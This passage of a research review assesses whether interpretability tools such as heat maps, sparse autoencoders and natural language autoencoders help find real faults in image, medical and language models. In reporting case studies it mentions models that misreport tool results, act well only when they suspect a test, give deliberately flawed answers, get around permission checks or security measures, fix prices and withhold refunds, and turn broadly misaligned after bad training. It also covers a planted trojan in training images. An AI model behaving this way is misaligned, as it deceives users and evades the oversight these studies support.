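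The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims and found the cause explicitly stated for only three, or 0.6%. Reading the descriptions of every token, instead of only the tokens the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the agent's original predictions improved AUROC by only 0.001, so the hints mostly repeated what the agent could already read in the conversation.

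The way researchers train NLAs may be part of the reason. One network describes an activation, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The first network's reward depends on how close the rebuilt version is to the original. The philosophers Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. This reward does not favour a true statement about causes over a false one that is equally useful for rebuilding. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, but this percentage does not measure whether the descriptions are true.

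The randomNum case also lacked the out-of-place traces that reveal many planted behaviours. An engineer could see "max" and "min" in the prompt, but she needed to know that these names caused the error.

### How far the result reaches

In CHIVE, the agent could read the model's activations but not change them. The team ruled out changes because an agent that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result, and changing activations is close to editing the prompt. This excludes an important group of white-box methods, those that test causes directly by changing activations. Šekrst and Geld describe a well-known example in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed a feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". CHIVE provides no evidence for or against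 using such experiments in debugging.

The highest achievable score on the test is also unknown, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. All three tools read activations, so the result does not cover methods that trace circuits through a model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues think that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, or that the information may be there for better tools to extract.

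A more basic limitation is that nobody needs to predict these results, since an engineer who wants to know whether renaming "max" would prevent the error can rename it and see. The researchers therefore call their test a proxy for harder cases where this kind of experiment is impossible. They argue that any test with known answers will have this weakness, and that a tool's failure on simple, checkable behaviours is a bad sign for its reliability on behaviours that can't be checked.

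Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, gives examples of those harder cases in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the team's blog post about the study. One is a model that avoids harming someone only because it has noticed that it is being tested. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would need a scenario realistic enough that the model no longer suspected a test, which may be extremely difficult to write. Another is a model that deliberately gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. Marks still expects white-box tools to be most useful in such cases. But he had thought they could plausibly help with CHIVE's questions too, for instance by showing that a show's place at the top of a list mattered unusually much to the model. He lowered his opinion of the tools when they did not help.

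One reader asked whether many of the behaviours might be simple habits learned from the training data, with no internal reasoning for a tool to detect. For example, if most lists of TV shows put the best one first, a model could learn to prefer the first item. That could explain the poor results, but ordinary bugs, such as relying on hospital tags, are the same kind of habit.

CHIVE's investigations are also useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues used them to train two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both models became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 at this task. The researchers then trained the models to explain their behaviour in words, and gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak models but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and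 often wrong.

The blog post also discusses Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Anthropic uses activation readers and SAEs in these reports to support statements about a model's reasoning, such as that it believed its way around a permission check was legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it believed otherwise. That is a causal claim, and the CHIVE results suggest that such tools provide limited evidence for causal claims. Most of these case studies do not report what a person or agent could have concluded from the conversation alone. The researchers recommend separating what the conversation shows from what only the tool revealed.

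## Case reports from image, medical and tabular models

Papers about faults that nobody planted usually describe how the fault was found, so readers can often distinguish what first raised suspicion from what the explanation added. In the best-known case, the explanation came first. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named this kind of fault after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading its questioner's body language.

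### The photographer's tag

The team compared two models that recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older model (100% would mean ranking every horse photograph above all the others).

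Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This attribution method starts with the model's output for a class and passes it back through the model layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output:

R₁ + R₂ + … = f(x).

The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag helped the model there too, and its test score did not reveal the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test sets often share the training data's shortcuts.

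Nobody had suspected that the tag affected the older model's output. The team confirmed that it did by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the picture as "horse". The team did not repair the model.

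This is strong evidence that a heat map can lead people to an unknown bug. Lapuschkin and colleagues go further and argue that the tag would probably have stayed hidden without methods like LRP, since it had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. But it may have gone unnoticed only because few people had looked. Anyone who browsed 20 random horse photographs had a 99% chance of seeing at least one tag (1 − 0.8²⁰), though they would also have had to realise that the tag appeared mainly on horses.

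### Sorting thousands of heat maps

A person cannot study a heat map for every image in a large dataset, so the same team developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a map for every image of one class and groups the maps into clusters by similarity. A person then looks at a few images from each cluster. For the horses, SpRAy found four clusters. In one, the model relied on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained photographs with the tag, upright in one cluster and wide in the other.

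SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the more reliable model. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded other photographs by repeating their edge pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue borders, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. The team had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They confirmed it by padding the images differently, which strongly affected the network's output.

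In the aeroplane case, clustering revealed a fault that the same people had missed when they inspected the heat maps by eye. Browsing the original photographs could not have revealed it, because the borders appeared only after the team had prepared the images for the network.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and a publicly available copy of the VGG-16 network. They scored each class by how cleanly its heat maps separated into clusters, then checked the most suspicious classes by hand. The clusters pointed to a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles.

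To test the score, the team examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a class contained a suspicious cue. In the other two groups, the score was little better than guessing. Some classes with very low scores also contained suspicious cues, so a low score does not rule them out.

The team concluded that people still had to make the final decision about which clusters mattered. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third most distinct of the 32 clusters contained bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be used to identify them.

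Anders and colleagues also compared a trojan with an imitation of a natural shortcut. For the natural shortcut, they added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in one training set. For the trojan, they added the patch to 10% of all pictures in another set and changed those pictures' labels to "aeroplane". A method that looks for unusual activations found the trojan images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but was hardly better than chance at finding the images with the natural-style shortcut. A patch that contradicts the rest of the picture has to affect the model strongly, whereas a patch on a real aeroplane only adds to the evidence. This supports the warning by Casper and colleagues that real bugs may be harder to find than trojans.

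### From discovery to repair

Anders and colleagues documented two repairs. The first adds the unwanted cue to pictures from every class and continues the training, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. The second needs no retraining. It finds the direction v (a vector of length 1) that represents the cue in the activations, then replaces each activation a with

a′ = a − v(v · a) + v(v · z),

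where z is the average activation for pictures without the cue. This fixes the amount of the cue at its usual level in clean pictures and leaves everything else in the activation unchanged.

To test the first repair, the team pasted each cue onto every validation picture and compared the repaired model with one that had received the same extra training on unmodified pictures. The repair clearly helped with the Chinese characters and with a jigsaw pattern that marked pictures of puzzles. It helped slightly with the mannequin heads. It made almost no difference with the garbage truck watermark. The heat maps had highlighted this watermark, but pasting it in barely harmed either model, so there was little to gain from removing the model's reliance on it.

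Repairing the model's internal activations seemed to work much better, but the team tested the repair by adding the same direction v that it had targeted. A good result could mean only that the model ignored v, so the team also checked the heat maps. These suggested that the repair had worked for the mannequin heads but had missed much of a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

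The most famous medical case began in the mid-1990s, when researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another model in the project, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

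The rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who should stay at home could have put patients with asthma in great danger.

The project decided against using the neural networks on patients. Its researchers assumed the networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They were more worried about similar patterns they could not see, for instance among pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one number.

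Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It was a generalised additive model, like the one in the census study by Kaur and colleagues, with curves for 46 features and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests, a less readable type of model (0.846). The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert could remove the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

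The team also found possible problems in the curves that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, possibly because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The team wanted to investigate before changing either term. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

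In this case, people read the model itself, so the example does not show that a heat map or another explanation added afterwards would have exposed the fault in a neural network. A table of death rates for patients with and without asthma would probably have revealed the pattern too, but the readable model displays every feature's effect, so nobody has to choose which table to make. A doctor still has to recognise that an effect is dangerous, which is easier for asthma than for an unfamiliar laboratory test.

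### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many researchers reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar models to test whether they could be trusted. They had reason to doubt the models before making any explanations, because the positive and negative images in the earlier studies typically came from different sources. In their own dataset of this kind, 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A model could use any consistent difference between the sources to tell positive images from negative ones.

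The first evidence came from ordinary testing. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. The team then tried simpler models and stricter labels, but the gap remained.

Saliency maps helped find the cues. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The team also trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, as one would hope, but often added or removed the side markers too.

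DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspected cues. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the models' predictions in the expected direction, and significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image, to imitate a difference in patient positioning, made the models more likely to predict COVID-19. These tests matter because a map may highlight a conspicuous mark that the model does not use, as Clark and colleagues showed with watermarks.

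The explanations therefore gave the team specific causes to test after other evidence had shown that something was wrong. The team recommended collecting and processing all the training images in the same way, but it did not repair the models.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that COVID-19 models did well on sources they had seen and poorly on new ones. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to search the dataset directly, using networks trained to detect one specific difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that difference as a shortcut. The networks found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset,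 but neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Sharpness affects the whole image, so a heat map could not have shown that shortcut as a particular spot.

### Faults that testing exposed

Explanations played a smaller part in the pneumonia research by Zech and colleagues, which relied mostly on tests at other hospitals and deliberate changes in disease rates. Their heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia, though later accounts sometimes blur this distinction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a pneumonia model, apparently theirs, that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers.

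The maps of the metal token could also have misled an engineer into thinking that covering the token would fix the model. The team had adjusted the maps to show only the most influential areas. When it divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per X-ray were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would have left many other clues.

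The same network design could also distinguish between departments within Mount Sinai. In one test, it correctly sorted all 6,254 portable X-rays by whether they came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model trained on a single hospital's data could use the department to help predict pneumonia.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found a serious fault in their model without an explanation method or data from another hospital. The model detected hip fractures in Mount Sinai X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. Facts about the hospital's procedures, such as which scanner was used and whether a doctor had marked the order as urgent, predicted fractures better on their own, with an AUC of 0.89. The model could also identify many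 of these facts from the image, including the scanner, almost perfectly in that case.

To find out whether the model relied on such facts, the team built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were alike in other ways. For each X-ray with a fracture, it chose the most similar case without one. Each set had just over 400 X-rays, about half of them with fractures:

| How the team chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
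|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital facts | 0.52 |

In the last set the model was no better than guessing. Matching by age and sex alone, as some earlier studies had done, would not have revealed the problem. The test measured how much the model depended on all the hospital facts together, which a heat map cannot do, but it did not separate their individual effects.

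Badgeley and colleagues then applied the test to another group's hip fracture model, which scored 0.99 on both random and matched patients. That model's training data contained more fractures, and it first zoomed in on the hip joint, which may have kept it from using cues at the edge of the picture. The team had less information for matching these patients, so the second result is less thorough. The method can only balance what the hospital has recorded, so it could miss the effect of a tag that nobody entered in a database.

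### Recent repairs in medical models

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, connected discovery and repair in one process and tried it on four medical datasets, covering skin cancer, the digestive tract, enlarged hearts and heart disease. Clustering or a similar method first presents unusual images and concepts to a person, who decides which are spurious. From a few examples, the engineer computes a direction h for the unwanted cue and gives every other image x a score,

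s = h · a(x),

where a(x) is the image's activation. People check the images with the highest scores and correct the labels, and the engineer computes h again. The resulting list of affected images then guides the repair.

The team reports that it identified and reduced the models' reliance on both planted and natural cues. This is better evidence that the process can fix bugs than that it can discover new ones. One of the natural cues was coloured plasters, which appear mostly beside harmless skin lesions, and the paper calls them a well-known example. The process can still save a great deal of labelling, because people no longer have to search the whole dataset for plasters.

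*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the judgement as well. The researchers trained an SAE on activations from chest X-rays and kept the 120 features that best separated images with a collapsed lung from the others. A language model then rated how spurious each feature was, without labels showing which patients had chest drains. One version of the rating looked specifically for tubes and drains, while another looked for anything that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, which is closer to a search for an unknown bug. But the researchers already knew that drains were a shortcut in these data.

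### Would data from another source have revealed the fault?

The obvious alternative to an explanation is to test the model on data from somewhere else. This did reveal two of the faults and would probably have revealed a third, but it might well have missed others:

| Fault | First sign of trouble | Would outside data have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Horse tag | Heat map | Probably, as a lower score on horses without tags |
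| Blue borders on aeroplanes | Clusters of heat maps | Probably not, if engineers prepared the images in the same way |
| ImageNet watermarks and other cues | Clusters of heat maps | Perhaps, for cues with a large effect |
| Asthma | Readable rule | Probably not, if other hospitals treated these patients similarly |
| COVID-19 shortcuts | Source of the data, then outside tests | Yes, in part |
| Pneumonia and hospital | Outside tests | Yes |
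| Hip fractures | Matched test sets | In part, since scanners differ but older patients fall everywhere |

The asthma case is the clearest exception. In a test on new patients, the model would have scored well for correctly predicting that those with asthma would survive. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that the pneumonia model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. No accuracy test can detect this fault, because it lies in how people plan to use the prediction.

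DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts learned by COVID-19 models also work at other hospitals. For example, their models used patients' positions, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. They conclude that hospitals should require explanations before using such models. Their results support using explanations alongside external tests, but explanations alone would not have shown how much the shortcuts mattered.

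A lower score on outside data can reveal a fault without showing its cause. A poor result on horses could come from the tag, unusual breeds or different cameras, and the heat map showed the team that it was the tag.

The horse tag and blue border cases show that explanations can lead people to real bugs they did not suspect. They do not reveal how often this happens, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts. Some successes may also go unreported, because a company that fixes a fault before release has little reason to announce it.

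## Case reports from language model developers

Anthropic has described several faults that it investigated before releasing a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February, describes strange behaviour in training and testing, and the white-box tools that the company used to study it. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented some of the same investigations as evidence for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The system card calls the tool used in these investigations an activation oracle, but it described each activation without being given a question, as an NLA does.

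### How an NLA learns to describe activations

To make an NLA, researchers retrain two copies of the model they want to study: a verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activations from them. Nobody knows what an activation really means, so the researchers can't mark a description as right or wrong. They use the reconstruction error instead:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

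where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from them more accurately.

The team measures progress by the share of variation explained, which is 1 − error/baseline. The baseline is the error from always guessing the average activation. In a hypothetical case with a baseline of 0.50 and an error of 0.15, the share explained would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

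This score does not require the text to be readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model has never received one of its own activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries from another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude pieces of text and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each piece ended. Training on these summaries brought the share of variation explained to 30% to 40%, and reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the score improved.

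NLA descriptions read like reports of a model's thoughts partly because the verbalizer started by imitating such reports. The team acknowledges that the summaries introduce unknown biases. It also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

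### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. In one test, the prompt was the first line of a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the NLA's description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training.

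Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the claims in NLA output against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The team therefore reads NLA output for recurring themes and looks for independent evidence before trusting it.

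These rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. They may not hold for claims about a model's reasoning, which engineers most want to know about. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer things that aren't in the activation.

Running an NLA on a whole transcript is also impractical above about 10,000 tokens, because the NLA writes several hundred tokens about each activation. Somebody has to choose which parts of a longer transcript to examine.

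### English prompts, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In the example Anthropic published, the model replied in Russian to an English message from someone in despair, who was sitting with a glass of vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room.

The model's activations pointed to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, the apparent cue. At the word "next", the tool's description included "the text opens with Russian", and an SAE feature for Russia became active. At "sitting", the tool described the message as broken English, "likely translated from Russian". When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

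The team then ran the tool on every token of five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language, and searched its descriptions for the names of languages. The language the model eventually used appeared long before the model wrote any of it. Other foreign languages rarely appeared.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it odd that the model settled on a language so early and so persistently, often without any plausible cue. They suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data, the examples that teach a model how to respond. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's native language from traces of translation. They later found training data like this.

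This is the clearest published case of an activation reader helping to find a real bug in a language model. The tool pointed to a possible source of the fault, and evidence from outside the model confirmed it. The team does not report how many faulty pairs it found or whether correcting them stopped the switching. The system card, published three months earlier, describes the early signs of Russian but does not mention the faulty data.

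An engineer might also have found the mismatched pairs without a white-box tool. When a model answers in the wrong language, an obvious check is to use a simple language detector to search its training data for English prompts with responses in other languages. The search would also return legitimate translation requests, but a person reading a few dozen results would probably have noticed the mismatched pairs.

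### A misreported result and a repeated wrong answer

Anthropic's automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its software tools. In one test, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model told the user that the result was 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

The early white-box evidence was misleading. According to Anthropic, SAE features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model meant to deceive the user. They then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature influences other features and the final output. The graph showed two competing features, one for "ends in 92" that was active on the calculator's result and one for "ends in 91" that was active on the original problem. The model had apparently worked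 out its own answer while reading the question, and that answer influenced the output more than the calculator's result did.

The activation reader also produced descriptions of deception, but only for tokens at or after the wrong report. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. As a further check, they had the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

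In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' account, the NLA suggested that the model had calculated the answer in advance, and the attribution graph confirmed it. In the system card, the graph itself provided the harmless explanation. The two accounts agree on the cause but leave it unclear how much the NLA contributed. As a general procedure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to produce hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to test them.

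An engineer could also test this explanation by giving the model a problem that is too hard to solve without the calculator. If the model reports 491 because it has already worked out the answer, it should report the calculator's result on the harder problem.

The other fault, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", appeared during training. Opus 4.6 would calculate the right answer to a problem and then give a different one. In one geometry problem, the model repeatedly calculated an area as 24 cm² but kept writing 48. It wrote that a demon had possessed it and finally submitted 48.

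The training records showed that the answer key for this problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic often saw the same behaviour on other problems with wrong keys. An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, and the activation reader's output for a token in the problem included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they had suspected memorised wrong answers before they used an NLA, so the tools supported an existing hypothesis, for which the answer key was more direct evidence.

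### Could someone have guessed the causes?

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether anyone needed an NLA to think of these causes. They described each behaviour without giving the cause, then asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for their five best explanations. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper came out, so they could not have read the answers there. Each model tried ten times per behaviour, and a newer model judged which guess, if any, matched the published cause.

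The test also included a fourth case from the NLA paper, which concerned an ability and not a fault. When Opus 4.6 writes a rhyming couplet, it seems to choose the final rhyme before it starts the second line. The table shows how often the published cause appeared:

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
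| Misreporting a tool's result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The published cause was among the first three guesses in 74 of the 80 attempts, and it was the first guess in 57. For the language-switching bug, Opus 4.1's first guess was malformed training data nine times out of ten, which seriously weakens the claim that the NLA was necessary for finding it.

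The test probably overstates how easy the causes were to guess. The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which made it easier to pick out revealing details. Nobody had such a neat summary during the original investigation. Anthropic researchers had also published the finding about rhymes for an earlier model in 2025, so it may have been in Opus 4.5's training data. And an engineer given three guesses would still have to find out which one is right.

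Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argued that NLAs are especially valuable because they need no question. They were struck by how early "Russian" appeared in the descriptions, and found it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. An activation oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may also guess a plausible answer from the question, whereas an NLA receives no question to guess from.

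That is a good argument for preferring an NLA to a tool that needs questions, but Karvonen and colleagues compared the NLA with using no white-box tool. Both groups may be right, because the early signs of Russian gave the team a reason to take one explanation seriously, but a language model could have listed the same explanation for a few cents.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, engineers mainly need help choosing between explanations, and NLAs did not improve an agent's ability to do that in the CHIVE experiment. To test the NLA's value directly, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same language-switching fault and training data, give only one group the NLA, and measure how long each group takes to find the faulty pairs.

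### How the faults came to light

The system card also describes faults in Opus 4.6 and its early versions that people found without white-box tools, which provides a rough comparison:

| Behaviour | How people noticed it | What white-box tools contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in another language | From the answers | A reason to suspect translated prompts |
| Misreporting a tool's result | Automated behavioural tests | A suspicion of deception, then a harmless explanation |
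| Answer thrashing | Review of training transcripts | Support for a cause already suspected |
| Avoiding long counting tasks | Review of training transcripts | None described |
| Fixing prices and withholding refunds in a simulated business | Observation by Andon Labs, an outside tester | None described |
| Suspecting a test during some training exercises | Monitoring of SAE features | The first sign of the problem |

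Developers first noticed the problem with white-box tools in only one of these cases. In a portion of the training transcripts, Anthropic monitored SAE features related to being tested. One class of features was active for a good reason in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, and from these Anthropic identified a few kinds of exercise that made the model suspicious. One exercise was meant to teach the model not to get drawn into increasingly sycophantic conversations. It started with many turns of an increasingly emotional exchange that the developers had written in advance, and the model wrote that the user might be testing it.

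This result is useful because developers can rewrite exercises that look artificial. But the model's transcripts usually included explicit statements that the exercise might be artificial, so searching the transcripts for such statements would probably have found many of the same exercises.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes similar monitoring on a large scale. An automated system flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation was in the top 1%. These included episodes in which the model manipulated others or got around security measures. Running a text-only search on the same transcripts would show how many of these episodes developers could have found without the features.

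### Misalignment that OpenAI induced

In OpenAI's main debugging studies with SAEs, the researchers mostly knew where the faults came from before they started. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers about one subject makes it behave badly in general. The researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

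To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained an SAE on the original model and looked for features that became more active after the bad training. One feature's activation increased much more after training on incorrect answers than on correct ones. The internet texts that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal and a fictional villain. The team called it the "misaligned persona" feature.

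They then tested whether the feature caused the bad behaviour. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, though some were incoherent. Subtracting it from the badly trained models reduced the misalignment, almost completely for a model trained on insecure code but less for one trained on bad legal information.

These experiments are much better evidence about causes than a feature's label alone. But the researchers did not discover the fault through them, because they had created it themselves and could measure it by asking the model ordinary questions. They also repaired the model trained on insecure code without relying on the SAE. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0%. OpenAI suggests that persona features could give early warning during training, which would be an advantage if the features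 changed before the model's answers did.

Searching for features that have changed has two drawbacks. It requires a version of the model without the fault, and the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, developed a method that needs only the faulty model. They collected prompts to which the model sometimes responded well and sometimes badly, then estimated how much each feature had contributed to each response. For one token of the prompt, the estimate is

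δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the loss on the response changes with the activation, and a lower loss means a more probable response. A large positive δ means the response would become less likely if the feature returned to its average level. With invented numbers, if g · d is −0.2 and the feature is 3 units above its average, δ is 0.6. If δ for a good response to the same prompt is only 0.1, the difference of 0.5 suggests the feature makes the bad response more likely relative to the good one. The researchers averaged these differences over many tokens and prompts, then selected the 100 features with the largest averages.

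The researchers tried the method on a model trained to give false health information, using 35 pairs of good and bad responses, and on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. For each model, they compared the 100 features the method picked with the 100 features whose activity differed most from that of a sound model. In both cases, more of the method's features changed the behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted them.

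The same feature ranked first for both models. It responded to angry political writing, and adding it made responses provocative and extreme. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report that it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. The white-box method showed that flattery and bad health advice shared an internal cause, which an engineer would probably not have guessed from the outputs. It is less clear how this helps with a repair, because the finding does not identify the training examples responsible. The researchers had planted the fault in the first model, and they do not say how the second acquired its fault.

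### A phrase in Tulu 3's training data

Researchers can also use an SAE to search training data directly. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran documents through a language model and recorded which of about 65,000 SAE features became active in each. They then looked for pairs of features with largely unrelated labels that appeared together far more often than chance would predict.

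The researchers applied the method to 10,000 of the examples used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an openly available language model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts often appeared with features for "hope" in the responses. When they read the examples, they saw that many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

To test whether Tulu 3 had learned this habit, they wrote new prompts that varied five characteristics. The model tended to add the sentence to mathematics problems that had several parts and a named character. It sometimes also added the sentence to programming problems of the same form, where it did not belong. A comparable model trained without this data never used the sentence.

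Unlike OpenAI's studies, this search began without a known fault. For comparison, the researchers gave the same data to a language model and asked it to list surprising correlations, and it missed this one. In separate tests, the SAE method reliably found planted correlations, while the language model's success depended on the order of the documents.

The bug is minor and may not have been a mistake. The sentence "I hope it is correct" came from a formatting instruction to the model that had written the examples, and Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the developers wanted Tulu 3 to learn the habit. A program that counts repeated sentences is simpler and might also have worked, since it would have ranked this one high. The program would not have linked the sentence to problems with several parts, but an engineer could have seen the link by reading the matching prompts.

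### Signs that a model suspects a test

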